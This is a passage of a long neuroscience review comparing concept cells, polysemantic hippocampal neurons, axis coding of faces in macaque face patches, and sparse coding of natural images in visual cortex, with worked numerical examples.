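Language models also measure relations between words in texts, which may not match the relations in a patient's memory. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* describes a hippocampal neuron that responded to pictures of an aeroplane and to the actor Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!*. Spoken words can also share properties other than meaning. According to *Attention is all you need (in the brain)*, hippocampal neurons encode a word's position as well as its meaning, and a neuron that responds most strongly at the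 ends of sentences would respond to a wide variety of nouns.

The recordings add two further difficulties. The words in the stories come every 0.38 seconds on average, whereas the 2005 study of concept cells counted spikes from 0.3 to 1 second after a picture appeared. If responses to speech are as slow, the spikes evoked by one word overlap with those evoked by the next. And if the researchers mistake two neighbouring neurons for one, the combined unit will seem to respond to unrelated words. Laboratory members sorted the spikes by hand and a colleague checked the results, which reduces but cannot remove this risk.

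### How dense is the code?

The neurons had an average lifetime sparseness of 0.369, on a scale from 0 for equal firing to every word to 1 for firing to a single word. The standard deviation was 0.305, so the neurons differed widely. A common formula for this score, with firing rates *r* for *n* words, is

[1 − (mean of *r*)² / (mean of *r*²)] / (1 − 1/*n*).

The researchers compared their neurons with simulated concept cells that respond to 0.2% to 1% of items, the range that Waydo and colleagues proposed. The real neurons were much less sparse. But the score depends on background firing and noise as well as how many words a neuron responds to, as four hypothetical neurons show.

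| Hypothetical neuron | Lifetime sparseness |
|---|---|
| Fires for one word in 100 and is otherwise silent | 1.00 |
| Fires 20 times a second for one word in 100, and twice a second for the rest | 0.41 |
| Fires equally for 63% of words and is otherwise silent | 0.37 |
| Fires at random twice a second, with each word heard once | 0.57 |

The second neuron responds to only one word in 100 but has almost the same score as the third, which responds to most words. We therefore can't infer from an average of 0.369 how many words a typical neuron responds to.

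To check that the broad firing was more than noise, the researchers estimated how much information each neuron's firing gives about the word. The estimate was higher than for simulated concept cells. That comparison is easy to pass, because a concept cell's firing does not distinguish most words from one another. Even a perfectly reliable on-off cell that responds to 0.5% of words conveys at most about 0.045 bits per word on average.

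The comparison of whole populations has a similar weakness. Words with similar embeddings produced similar patterns of activity, and the match improved as the researchers included more neurons. Simulated concept cells showed almost no match. But if every cell fires only for its own word, *dog* is as far from *cat* as from *galaxy*, so the simulation was almost bound to give this result. Recordings suggest that real concept cells often respond to several related things, such as two actresses from the same series, so a population of them would reproduce some relations of meaning. The results are evidence against a hippocampus made up entirely of single-word cells, which few researchers propose.

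### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Even if every neuron in the study responds to unrelated words, the hippocampus need not represent more features than it has coding dimensions. Its features could lie along directions that are not aligned with single neurons, which Olah regards as trivially distributed. The encoding model has only 100 dimensions, far fewer than the hippocampus has neurons, so its success doesn't show whether the hippocampus uses this arrangement or superposition.

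One of the researchers' own tests fits composition at least as well. They divided the words into high and low groups along each of the 100 dimensions, trained a linear readout on 70% of the words and tested it on the rest, which it classified better than chance. A readout can generalise like this when words share features, just as it can find the colour of a new coloured shape in the semi-local code, and this doesn't require more features than dimensions.

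Yan and Hayden argue that language suits superposition because it involves many concepts, few of which occur together, so they can share neurons with little risk of confusion. This explains why superposition would be useful, but doesn't show that it occurs. The need for extra capacity is also unclear. By Waydo and colleagues' figures, the MTL has a billion neurons and a person has at most 30,000 familiar objects to represent, which leaves more than 30,000 neurons for each object. Sharing would be necessary only if the MTL also represents something more numerous than objects, such as memories of particular events, or if its neurons' activity is so strongly correlated that they provide few separate dimensions.

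The spread of preferred nouns is the best hint of superposition in the data, since a network can avoid interference by assigning words that seldom occur together to the same neuron. A more direct test would measure how often a neuron's preferred words occur together in ordinary speech, and whether the readout gets worse when they do.

### The same words in different stories

The researchers estimated each neuron's tuning separately for each story. In all 15 patients, the estimates differed significantly more between stories than between random halves of the same story. The difference did not grow with the time between stories, so gradual drift in the recordings is an unlikely cause. But each story has its own subject and vocabulary, and a model fitted to different words can give different weights even if the neuron has not changed.

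This result seems to conflict with Rey and colleagues' finding that a change of story rarely alters a neuron's response to a person or place, but the difference may come from what each study measured. Rey and colleagues tested only that response in each neuron, while the speech study compared each neuron's tuning across all the nouns. A neuron could therefore keep its strongest response and still appear to have changed in the speech study.

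The arrangement of words in the population was more stable than the tuning of its neurons. For each of the 15 pairs of stories, the researchers took the nouns that occurred in both and measured the distances between the activity patterns those nouns evoked in each story. The two sets of distances had an average correlation of 0.206, compared with −0.001 for mismatched words. This is clearly above chance, but one set of distances accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. Noise lowers the correlation, so the arrangement may be more stable than this. But a noun sounds much the same in both stories, so some of the agreement could come from its sound.

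In another analysis, the patterns for a repeated noun differed more when its contexts differed more. The researchers connect this with *pattern separation*, in which the hippocampus gives similar experiences distinct patterns. But they defined context by the same neurons' firing during the preceding words. A slow rise or fall in firing that lasted longer than a few words would make both the contexts and the responses more alike, regardless of what the words meant.

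### One arrangement for two languages

A second study from the group, published in *Cell* in 2026, makes shared sounds a less likely explanation because it compared two languages, and most translations sound different. *The tower that never fell* (Yan, 2026) describes recordings from the hippocampus of four patients who had learned English and Spanish by the age of about five. The patients listened to stories for about two hours in each language, read matched phrases aloud and talked with native speakers of both.

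Only a few percent of neurons responded similarly to a word and its translation, such as *friends* and *amigos*. Most had quite different preferences in the two languages. Yet when two English words evoked similar patterns of activity, their Spanish translations tended to evoke similar patterns too. This remained true when the researchers left out the few neurons that responded similarly in both languages, according to Infobae's *Cambian las palabras, no los conceptos* (2026).

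Yan explains the result as a rotation. A simple example uses two neurons, with firing measured above or below their average rates.

| Word | English: neurons 1 and 2 | Spanish: neurons 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dog / *perro* | 3, 1 | −1, 3 |
| cat / *gato* | 3, 2 | −2, 3 |
| galaxy / *galaxia* | −3, −1 | 1, −3 |

Neuron 1 fires most for the animals in English but for the galaxy in Spanish. The Spanish patterns are the English ones rotated by 90 degrees, so the distances between the words are the same in both languages. A readout can use neuron 1 in English and neuron 2 in Spanish to distinguish the animals from the galaxy. Yan suggests that separate readouts stop the languages from interfering with each other.

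The study is good evidence that a hippocampal neuron's preferences can change while the population still reflects how words relate in meaning. It is weaker evidence for a single store of meaning. Two separate stores, each organised by meaning, would also have the same shape, since the words for dog and cat are close in meaning in either language. Nearly the same neurons took part to nearly the same degree in both languages, but two separate codes could use the same neurons. The result does not favour superposition either, because a rotation does not require more features than dimensions. Yan also cautions that the study included only four people and two related languages.

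### Pictures and running speech

Yan and Hayden propose that concept cells and polysemantic neurons belong to a continuum, and they do not think their results refute concept cells. In their view, isolated pictures favour dedicated neurons, while running speech, in which thousands of concepts pass quickly, favours polysemantic ones. However, the two kinds of experiment differ in more than context.

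| | Picture screening (2005) | Running speech (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | About 94 pictures | 7,346 words, including repeats |
| Time per item | 1 second | 0.38 seconds on average |
| Repetition | Six times each | As often as a word occurs |
| Choice of items | Partly to suit the patient | The same stories for everyone |
| Main risk | Missing other things that drive the neuron | Missing the one thing that drives it |

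In the 2005 study, 30 of 343 single units responded invariantly to a person or thing. At the same rate, the 498 neurons would include about 44 concept cells. Many of these might have been nearly silent or fired only at background rates, because a neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston has little to respond to in a story that never mentions her. Researchers who use pictures report the small group of neurons that pass a strict test, while those who use speech describe the whole population, so both descriptions could be correct without any neuron changing how it codes.

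Language alone does not seem to make hippocampal responses dense. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* reports neurons that fired differently for particular repeated words in a memory task, and describes this code as sparse. Concept cells also keep their preferences in sentences, at least in short tests. Dijksterhuis and colleagues found a neuron that responded to a picture of the film character Shrek but not to other pictures. It later responded to his name in a sentence as well, as Technology Networks' *How Does Our Brain’s Memory System Process Pronouns?* explains. But the sentences mentioned few other things, so the test could have missed responses to unrelated words.

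Recording the same neurons during both picture tests and stories could settle much of this. Researchers could use pictures to find a neuron that responds to Shrek, then play the patient an hour of stories in which Shrek appears now and then. If the neuron also responded reliably to a set of unrelated nouns, it would have seemed selective for Shrek only because the picture test was short. If it fired only for Shrek and things connected with him, the hippocampus would contain concept cells alongside its more broadly tuned neurons.

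## Face neurons in the monkey: axes or individuals

Faces are easier to measure than words because they all have the same parts in roughly the same places. A few dozen numbers can describe a face well enough to redraw it, so an experimenter can make new faces by choosing the numbers and predict how a neuron will respond to each. Monkeys have *face patches*, small regions of the temporal lobe with high concentrations of neurons that respond selectively to faces. In a patch called AM, near the front of the lobe, some neurons respond to only a few individuals, seen from any angle. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The code for facial identity in the primate brain*, tested whether such neurons stand for individuals.

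### Faces made from fifty numbers

Chang and Tsao began with photographs of 200 people facing the camera and marked 58 landmarks on each. The positions of the landmarks give the *shape* of a face. They warped every photograph until its landmarks matched the average positions, which left only the *appearance*, such as the colour of the hair. They used principal component analysis on shape and appearance separately to find the directions along which the faces varied most, and kept 25 directions for each. Every face is then a point in a 50-dimensional space centred on the average face. Most dimensions affect several parts of the face at once. The first shape dimension, for example, changes the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes.

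They drew 2,000 random faces from this space and showed them to two macaques for 150 milliseconds each, three to five times per neuron. They recorded 205 neurons, 106 in the middle face patches and 99 in AM, which appears to be the last stage of face processing in this part of the brain. Neurons in the middle patches were more sensitive to shape, and those in AM to appearance. This fits earlier evidence that AM neurons respond to the same face from different angles, since turning the head moves the landmarks that define shape.

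A typical neuron's firing rate rose or fell steadily along several dimensions, about six on average. The rate is therefore roughly a constant plus a weighted sum of the 50 numbers that describe the face. Without noise, 50 neurons with independent sets of weights would be enough to recover all 50 numbers. Chang and Tsao used linear regression on the responses to 1,999 faces to predict the numbers from the firing rates, then reconstructed the one remaining face. When they compared a reconstruction with 40 candidate faces, the closest candidate was the right one about 75% of the time, against 2.5% by chance. People asked to match a reconstruction to either the right face or a random one chose correctly in 88% of trials.

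### The axis code

A neuron that computes a weighted sum projects each face onto one direction in the space, its *axis*, measuring how far the face lies along it. Suppose the space has only two dimensions, nose width *x* and eye size *y*, both measured from the average face, and a neuron fires 20 + 3*x* + 4*y* times a second. Its axis points in the direction (3, 4). Changing a face by (−4, 3), which makes the nose narrower and the eyes larger, doesn't change the firing rate, because 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0. The direction (−4, 3) is at right angles to the axis and is called a *null direction*.

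The table compares this neuron with one tuned to a stored face, A. The second neuron's rate is 32 minus three times the distance between A and the face in view.

| Face | Nose width, eye size | Axis neuron | Neuron tuned to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 0 | 32 | 32 |
| B | 0, 3 | 32 | 17 |
| C | −4, 6 | 32 | 2 |
| Average face | 0, 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Caricature of A | 8, 0 | 44 | 20 |

The axis neuron responds equally to A, B and C, although A has a wide nose and C a narrow one. It responds more to a caricature of A than to A because it has a preferred direction rather than a preferred face. A null direction can also be a single feature that doesn't affect the neuron's response. Science News' *Brains encode faces piece by piece* gives the example of lip shape for a neuron tuned to nose width and eye size. With 50 dimensions, every neuron has 49 independent null directions.

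Chang and Tsao tested the prediction and found that the firing of AM neurons barely changed along directions at right angles to their axes. Simulated neurons tuned to stored faces, with the same noise and sparseness, showed a clear peak. In 32 neurons, an axis model explained 57% of the variance in responses to faces left out of the fitting, compared with 42% for a stored-face model. Noise limited any model to about 71%. The axis model's performance depended heavily on the choice of dimensions, dropping to about 30% when they were based on photographs without aligned landmarks.

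In the most direct test, they calculated a neuron's axis while still recording from it and generated new faces for that neuron. Across 22 neurons, firing varied only 8.5% as much along the main null direction as along the axis. Very different faces could therefore produce almost the same response.

The highly selective neurons in AM had null directions too. If a neuron responds only to faces far along its axis, few faces will activate it, and it will seem selective for certain people. But those faces can differ greatly along the null directions, which explains why some of these neurons respond to several faces that look nothing alike.

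Chang and Tsao concluded that the face patches contain no detectors for individual people. They think these patches measure faces and a later stage identifies the person. The code they describe is distributed, but it doesn't need superposition, because the face patches have far more neurons than face space has dimensions.

### Were these the wrong faces?

The monkeys had never met any of the people whose faces they saw, and most of the faces did not belong to real people. Bowers, Martin and Gale (2019), in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, argue that responses to unfamiliar faces are irrelevant because grandmother cells are supposed to identify familiar things. In an interview about the 2017 article, Tsao had asked how a brain could have enough cells for the six billion people one might recognise. Bowers replies, as he did about McClelland's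 tulip, that the brain needs such cells only for familiar things.

Bruno Rossion and Jessica Taubert, who study face recognition, also think that Chang and Tsao rejected a straw man, but for the opposite reason. In a 2017 commentary on the article, Rossion and Taubert write that their field had long favoured population codes and had never seriously considered the idea of one neuron per face. According to Bowers, they add that a linear readout can succeed even when it uses neurons that are not important for recognising faces.

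The objection about familiar faces is weaker than it first appears. A neuron for a familiar person should still respond to strangers who resemble that person, and respond less as the resemblance decreases. The stored-face model predicts this pattern, but it fitted the neurons' responses worse than the axis model did.

However, one of Chang and Tsao's own simulations supports Bowers. They trained an artificial network to recognise 500 people, with one output unit for each person, and the most active unit gave the network's answer. They then tested these units on the 2,000 unfamiliar faces. The axis model explained 80% of the variance in the units' activity and the stored-face model 67.5%, so the units looked like axis neurons even though each was designed to stand for one person. A single axis can pick out one person from a limited set of familiar people if that person's face lies further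 along it than any of the others. A neuron that shows axis tuning to unfamiliar faces could therefore still identify one familiar person.

### Recordings with familiar faces

For *A fast link between face perception and memory in the temporal pole*, Landi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2021) recorded from a face patch in the temporal pole, the front end of the temporal lobe. Neurons there responded to faces the monkeys knew personally. According to DW's *New memory cells found in brain*, these responses were up to three times as strong as those to faces the monkeys had seen only on a screen. The researchers found no neuron devoted to one individual, but Winrich Freiwald, who led the research, told Live Science that "in some sense, you can say they are grandmother neurons", because the cells combine vision with memory.

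*Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (She, Benna and colleagues, 2024) questions whether the temporal pole specialises in familiar faces. It points out that Landi and colleagues compared faces known in person with faces known from pictures, but never showed completely new ones. An earlier monkey study, *Neural Representations of Personally Familiar and Unfamiliar Faces*, acknowledged the same gap in its own design.

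She and colleagues recorded from the temporal pole, AM and a face patch in the perirhinal cortex, a region important for visual memory. When about two-thirds of the faces were familiar, all three patches responded more weakly to familiar faces than to new ones. When the researchers mixed 36 familiar faces with 1,000 new ones, the difference reversed, even for identical images. The average response therefore depends on what else the monkey has been seeing, which makes it a poor sign of familiarity.

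The neurons' axes gave a more stable result. For each neuron, She and colleagues calculated one axis from the new monkey faces and another from the 36 familiar ones. Nine of the familiar faces belonged to monkeys the animals saw every day, and the animals had learned the others from pictures and videos over at least a month. The two axes agreed at first. In AM they began to diverge about 105 milliseconds after a face appeared, and in the perirhinal patch somewhat later. The change was much weaker in the temporal pole. The familiar faces that produced the strongest responses were often near the middle of the original axis, so a general increase or decrease in firing cannot explain the change. Silencing the perirhinal patch with a drug did not prevent the change in AM.

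She and her colleagues speculate that the second code helps the brain store faces. In a pure axis code, the number of faces a network can recall grows only with the number of dimensions in the face space. Small nonlinear distortions let that number grow with the number of neurons, as in a Hopfield network.

These faces come much closer to the test Bowers wanted, since the monkeys identified familiar faces better than new ones. An axis described the responses to familiar faces about as well as the responses to an equal number of new ones. This is evidence against a patch full of neurons that each respond only to one familiar face. But Chang and Tsao's simulated units represented individuals and still fitted an axis, so a good fit does not rule out a neuron that serves to identify one person.

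### A reversal after a tenth of a second

Things other than a familiar face can also change a neuron's axis. Shi, Bi and colleagues, including Tsao, compared how face neurons respond to human faces and to other objects in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026). They described some 1,500 faces and 1,400 objects by 60 dimensions taken from AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. For each neuron, they calculated one axis from the faces and another from the objects. If the neuron had a single fixed axis, the two should agree.

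Averaged over the whole response, the two axes were unrelated, and neither could predict the neuron's responses to the other kind of image. Shi and colleagues found the reason by dividing the response into 20-millisecond windows. From about 50 to 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, both axes pointed towards faces, so a neuron fired more the more face-like the image was. Then the face axis reversed along the main dimensions in 62% of neurons in one of the middle patches and, slightly later, in 57% of those in AM, while the object axis did not change. The neurons also became sensitive to finer differences, such as the distance between the eyes or the shape of the chin. In the same analysis, the two axes agreed for units in AlexNet, which each have one axis by construction.

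The switch helps to tell faces apart. Early responses gave better reconstructions of a face with only a few neurons, but late responses gave better ones with many. A readout trained on early responses failed completely on late ones, and vice versa.

Chang and Tsao had counted spikes from 50 to 300 milliseconds after each face appeared, a window that includes both codes. Their weights therefore describe an average over time. A weighted sum can still describe a neuron's responses to faces within a short window, but the weights are not the same for every image and every moment.

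### When the strongest stimuli mislead

An axis neuron can be described almost completely and still not stand for anything with a name. In the 2017 recordings, 50 weights and a simple curve accounted for about 80% of the variance not due to noise, but the weights don't correspond to any person or part of the face. Some face neurons may be easier to name. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* swapped the eyes, mouths, heads and bodies of different macaques in photographs. Most neurons in AM and a nearby patch responded to particular local features and showed little selectivity for combinations.

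The inputs that activate an axis unit most strongly may have almost nothing visible in common. Suppose 50 features vary independently and by equal amounts. Two random faces are typically 10 standard deviations apart. Two faces that both fall in the top 1% for a given unit are typically 9.9 apart, because they need to be similar on only one of the 50 dimensions. A researcher who saw only these faces could easily mistake the unit for a polysemantic one, just as a map of preferred words could hide that a neuron measures only loudness. In real faces some features vary more than others, which may make the resemblance easier to see, but it can still be very hard to find, as it was for the neurons in AM.

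Blending a neuron's strongest inputs can show whether it encodes an axis or individual faces. In the two-dimensional example, face B lies exactly halfway between A and C, and the axis neuron responds to all three at a rate of 32. A unit that stored A and C as two separate faces would, by the same formula, respond at 32 to each of them but at only 17 to B. This test needs a space in which the halfway point between two inputs is itself a meaningful input. Chang and Tsao had such a space for faces, but the halfway point between other inputs, such as a poem and a pair of dice, is much less obvious.

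## Sparse coding of natural images in visual cortex

Chang and Tsao could describe a face neuron by its axis, but their account doesn't predict which axes the neurons should have. The theory of sparse coding makes such a prediction for the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Many V1 neurons, called *simple cells*, respond to an edge or bar at one position and orientation. One can describe a simple cell by a map of weights, which are positive where light raises its firing rate and negative where light lowers it. The map is localised (it covers a small part of the image), oriented, and band-pass (the cell responds most to detail within a limited range of sizes). The theory derives these three properties from the statistics of photographs.

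### Efficient coding

In 1954 the psychologist Fred Attneave pointed out that images are highly redundant. Most points are about as bright as their neighbours, so one can often guess a hidden part of an image from its surroundings. Barlow proposed in 1961 that the early sensory system recodes its input to reduce this redundancy. Researchers now call this idea *efficient coding*.

A two-pixel example shows how recoding works. Suppose each pixel is black or white with equal probability, and the two match nine times out of ten. Each pixel has an *entropy* (the average information needed to specify its value) of 1 bit. The pair has an entropy of only 1.47 bits, because the first pixel mostly predicts the second. If we replace the second pixel with a unit that turns on only when the two pixels differ, the new code still specifies both pixels. The new unit is sparse, since it is on only one time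 in ten, and it has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The entropies of the first pixel and the new unit add up to the pair's 1.47 bits, so the two are statistically independent.

But removing the correlations between pairs of pixels does not produce receptive fields like those of simple cells. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, illustrate this with principal component analysis, which Chang and Tsao later used on faces. It produced 64 patterns from 8 × 8-pixel patches of natural scenes. Most of the patterns spread over the whole patch and looked like no known cortical receptive field. The method gives the same patterns for random noise that has the same mix of coarse and fine detail as natural scenes but no edges. An edge is a relation among many pixels, so a method that uses only correlations between pairs cannot detect it.

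### The objective and the algorithm

Olshausen and Field treat an image patch *I* as a weighted sum of patterns from a dictionary:

*I*(*x*, *y*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a<sub>i</sub>φ<sub>i</sub>*(*x*, *y*).

The patterns *φ<sub>i</sub>* are the same for all images. The coefficients *a<sub>i</sub>* change from image to image and correspond to the activity of neurons. Olshausen and Field conjectured that a few patterns from a large dictionary are enough to describe any natural image. They therefore looked for the dictionary and coefficients that minimise

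*E* = Σ<sub>*x*,*y*</sub> [*I*(*x*, *y*) − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a<sub>i</sub>φ<sub>i</sub>*(*x*, *y*)]² + λ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *S*(*a<sub>i</sub>*/σ).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is a penalty on activity. λ sets the balance between them, and σ only sets a scale. For the penalty they tried |*x*|, log(1 + *x*²) and −e<sup>−*x*²</sup>, with similar results. Each of these is lower when activity is concentrated in a few coefficients than when it is spread out. With the logarithm, for example, the penalty is 0.69 for one coefficient of 1 and 0.81 for two coefficients of 0.71, which have the same sum of squares.

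The algorithm alternates between two steps. In the *inference* step it keeps the dictionary fixed and finds the coefficients that minimise *E* for a given patch. In the *learning* step it keeps the coefficients fixed and changes each pattern slightly, in proportion to its coefficient multiplied by the remaining error. For example, if a pattern has a positive coefficient and the reconstruction is too dark at some pixel, the pattern becomes a little brighter there.

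With these two steps alone, the patterns could grow without limit, because doubling every pattern and halving every coefficient lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Olshausen and Field prevented this by adjusting the length of each pattern so that all coefficients kept the same variance.

They first tested the algorithm on artificial images made from sparse combinations of single pixels, gratings or small striped patches, and it recovered the components each time. They then took 16 × 16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, which they had filtered to even out the strength of coarse and fine detail and remove the finest detail. The dictionary had 192 patterns, which started as random noise. The algorithm updated them after every 100 patches, and they became stable after about 400,000 patches.

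Nearly all the learned patterns were localised, oriented and band-pass, and together they covered the range of positions, orientations and scales. Their spatial-frequency bandwidth averaged 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and their length-to-width ratio was 1.3, compared with about 2 for the cells. The coefficients had an average entropy of 4.0 bits, down from 4.6 with the random patterns, and the reconstruction error was 10% of the variance in the images. The objective has no term for edges or orientations, so the patterns' properties must come from the photographs and the sparseness term.

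### One inference by hand

The inference step makes the patterns compete, as a two-pixel image can show. Suppose the dictionary contains three patterns of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and λ and σ both equal 1.

Suppose the image is (3, 4). Multiplying each pattern by the image, pixel by pixel, and adding up the products gives matches of 3, 4 and 5. Coefficients of 3 and 4 on the first two patterns reproduce the image exactly, and so does a coefficient of 5 on the third alone. The total activity is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second.

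The best solution uses only the third pattern and leaves a small error. With a coefficient *a* on this pattern, *E* is (5 − *a*)² + *a*, which is smallest at *a* = 4.5. The squared error is then 0.25 and *E* is 4.75. The best solution that uses only the first two patterns has coefficients of 2.5 and 3.5 and gives *E* = 6.5.

The first unit stays silent because the third has already accounted for the part of the image that the first unit matches. Statisticians call this effect *explaining away*. The two patterns overlap by 0.6, so the first unit's remaining input is 3 − 0.6 × 4.5 = 0.3, which is below the 0.5 that a unit must exceed to come on with this penalty. The same calculation for two other images gives the rest of the table.

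| Image | Unit for (1, 0) | Unit for (0, 1) | Unit for (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

The third image is the sum of the first two. If the units were linear, each unit's response to it would be the sum of its responses to the first two, so the first unit would respond at 2.5. Instead, the first unit's response drops to zero when the second pixel is also lit, although lighting the second pixel alone has no effect on it. The third unit responds only to the combination. The image model is linear, since every reconstruction is a weighted sum, but the step from an image to its coefficients is nonlinear.

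### More patterns than dimensions

A dictionary like this one, with three patterns for two dimensions, is *overcomplete*. In two dimensions, two independent patterns are enough to reproduce any image, and with only these and no penalty, each coefficient would be a fixed weighted sum of the pixels. With a third pattern, infinitely many sets of coefficients give the same image. The penalty selects a sparse set, and which patterns it includes depends on the image. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, suggest that this dependence could explain the mild nonlinearities of real simple cells.

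The extra patterns also make sparser descriptions possible. Without the third pattern, the image (3, 4) would need two active units. V1 has more than enough neurons for such a code. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) cites theoretical work in which V1 neurons outnumber their inputs from the thalamus, the relay between eye and cortex, by at least 200 to one. The 1996 dictionary had 192 patterns for 256 pixels, so it was not clearly overcomplete, although the filter had lowered the number of meaningful dimensions. The match with simple cells therefore does not depend on a very large dictionary.

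An overcomplete sparse code is close to the reverse of superposition. Overlapping patterns in an image share pixels, much as features in superposition share a network's units, but the code gives each pattern its own unit. The code is therefore local for the patterns and distributed for whole images. This is why researchers have since fitted sparse dictionaries to the activity of artificial networks instead of images. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work.

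### Sparser responses to larger scenes

In the example, the second pixel could silence the first unit but not excite it. Similarly, each V1 neuron has a *classical receptive field*, the region where a stimulus can make it fire, and a surround, where a stimulus has little effect alone but can change the neuron's response to a stimulus in the receptive field. If V1 selects sparse descriptions, showing it more of a scene should make its neurons more selective.

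Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, tested this with 61 neurons in two macaques. The monkeys kept their gaze still while a film showed what would have passed over the neuron's receptive field if they had been looking around a photograph. The researchers varied how much of the photograph was visible and measured lifetime sparseness, as a percentage, with the formula given earlier for the hippocampal neurons.

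| Width of the visible patch, in receptive fields | Mean lifetime sparseness | Kurtosis of pooled responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 4.1 |
| 2 | 52% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 61% | 8.7 |
| 4 | 62% | 10.2 |

Kurtosis rises when responses become either very weak or very strong, with fewer in between. The surround changed the response significantly in 29% of the film frames, reducing firing about 4.5 times as often as increasing it.

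The neurons' responses also became less alike as the patches grew. Vinje and Gallant treated each neuron's responses to the frames as a vector and measured the angle between the vectors of pairs of neurons. An angle of 90 degrees would mean the two neurons never fired for the same frame. The average angle rose from 51 degrees with the smallest patches to 67 degrees with the largest, as one would expect if sparse coding reduces redundancy.

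But two of their controls limit what we can conclude from these numbers. Part of the sparseness comes from the brief burst of spikes after each simulated eye movement. When the researchers averaged the responses over each pause between movements, sparseness fell to 23% for the smallest patches and 45% for the largest, although it still rose with patch size. In the other control, sequences of gratings produced about as much sparseness as natural scenes in the 22 neurons tested. General suppression by the surround could produce the same result, even if it does not select a sparse description of a particular scene. The researchers also recorded the two neurons of each pair in separate sessions, so they could only estimate how the population behaves at one moment.

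Later work extends the result to animals that move their eyes freely. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* (2022) reports that V1 neurons respond more strongly, and to fewer parts of an image, when the animal is looking around than when the image is flashed in front of it.

### Growing ferrets and sleeping rats

The theory doesn't specify how sparse V1 should be, so it is hard to tell whether 62% is a lot. A high score could simply reflect the selectivity of V1 neurons. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, therefore looked at changes in sparseness. If V1 learns a sparse code from experience, its responses should become sparser as an animal grows up. Berkes and colleagues confirmed that the responses of a sparse coding model with 48 units became sparser as it learned from natural images.

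In 15 ferrets watching scenes from a film, sparseness instead fell with age. The ferrets ranged from about 30 days old, when their eyes open, to 151 days old. The rank correlation with age was −0.65 for lifetime sparseness, and −0.75 and −0.79 for two measures of population sparseness. The neurons' responses also became more dependent on one another, whereas efficient coding predicts less redundancy.

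A second test used anaesthesia. In the model, units compete through their connections with each other. Without these connections, all three units in the two-pixel example would respond to the image (3, 4), with activities of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Light anaesthesia with isoflurane is thought to disrupt such connections within the cortex while mostly sparing the input from the eyes, so it should make V1 activity less sparse. In three rats, Berkes and colleagues found instead that sparseness increased with the dose.

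Anaesthesia also lowered the rats' overall firing, which alone can raise the usual sparseness score. But one of the three measures, meant to be unaffected by a uniform drop in firing, rose too. The result also complicates the findings of *The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex* (Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson, 2009), which come from anaesthetised ferrets. Neurons in that study differed widely in sparseness. The neurons' median rate of 4.1 spikes per second was slightly higher than one would predict from the brain's energy budget, and it could be higher still in awake ferrets.

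In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* (2013), Zylberberg and DeWeese replied to the argument from development. They simulated a network of 250 spiking neurons that inhibit one another and adjust their thresholds to maintain a target firing rate. Sparseness fell during learning when the thresholds and inhibition started high, and rose when they started low. Both versions reached a similar final state, and their receptive fields matched those of 250 macaque simple cells equally well.

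Zylberberg and DeWeese got the same result with Olshausen and Field's original program by changing only the size of the initial patterns. Small patterns need large coefficients, which the penalty discourages. If the pattern (0.6, 0.8) were a tenth as long, it would need a coefficient of 50 to reproduce the image (3, 4). The penalty would then be 50, twice the squared error of 25 from leaving the image out, so the unit would stay inactive. As the patterns grow during learning, more units become active.

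This reply shows that the ferret data do not refute sparse coding, but it does so by removing a prediction. If the theory allows sparseness to rise or fall during development, neither trend supports it. The reply also addresses only part of the evidence. Zylberberg and DeWeese acknowledge that the growing dependence between neurons conflicts with the usual arguments from redundancy, and that the difference between awake and anaesthetised animals may also be a problem.

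### Counting active neurons

Until recently, researchers had to estimate population sparseness in monkeys from neurons recorded a few at a time. Tang and colleagues measured it directly with two-photon calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein makes active neurons light up under a microscope. They showed 2,250 natural images to two awake macaques, imaging 1,225 neurons in one and 982 in the other. On average, only 6.0 neurons in the first monkey and 4.1 in the second responded to an image at more than half their maximum, about 0.5% of each population. Each neuron responded this strongly to about 0.5% of the images.

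Lifetime and population averages counted from the same responses always agree, so the agreement that Tang and colleagues present as a finding was guaranteed for these two percentages. The direct measurement does show that strong responses are spread across the images, with a few neurons responding strongly to each, rather than concentrated in a few images that activate all the neurons.

The figure of 0.5% also depends on the number of images. Suppose a neuron's responses follow an exponential distribution, in which stronger responses are steadily rarer. It would exceed half its maximum for about 9% of images in a test with 100, but for only about 2% in a test with 2,250, because the maximum is usually higher in a larger set. The macaque neurons were sparser than this hypothetical one, but no single percentage describes how sparse they are. The percentage also can't be compared with Vinje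 and Gallant's score. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* seems to confuse the two scales when it describes Tang's values of 0.49 and 0.41 as somewhat lower than its own.

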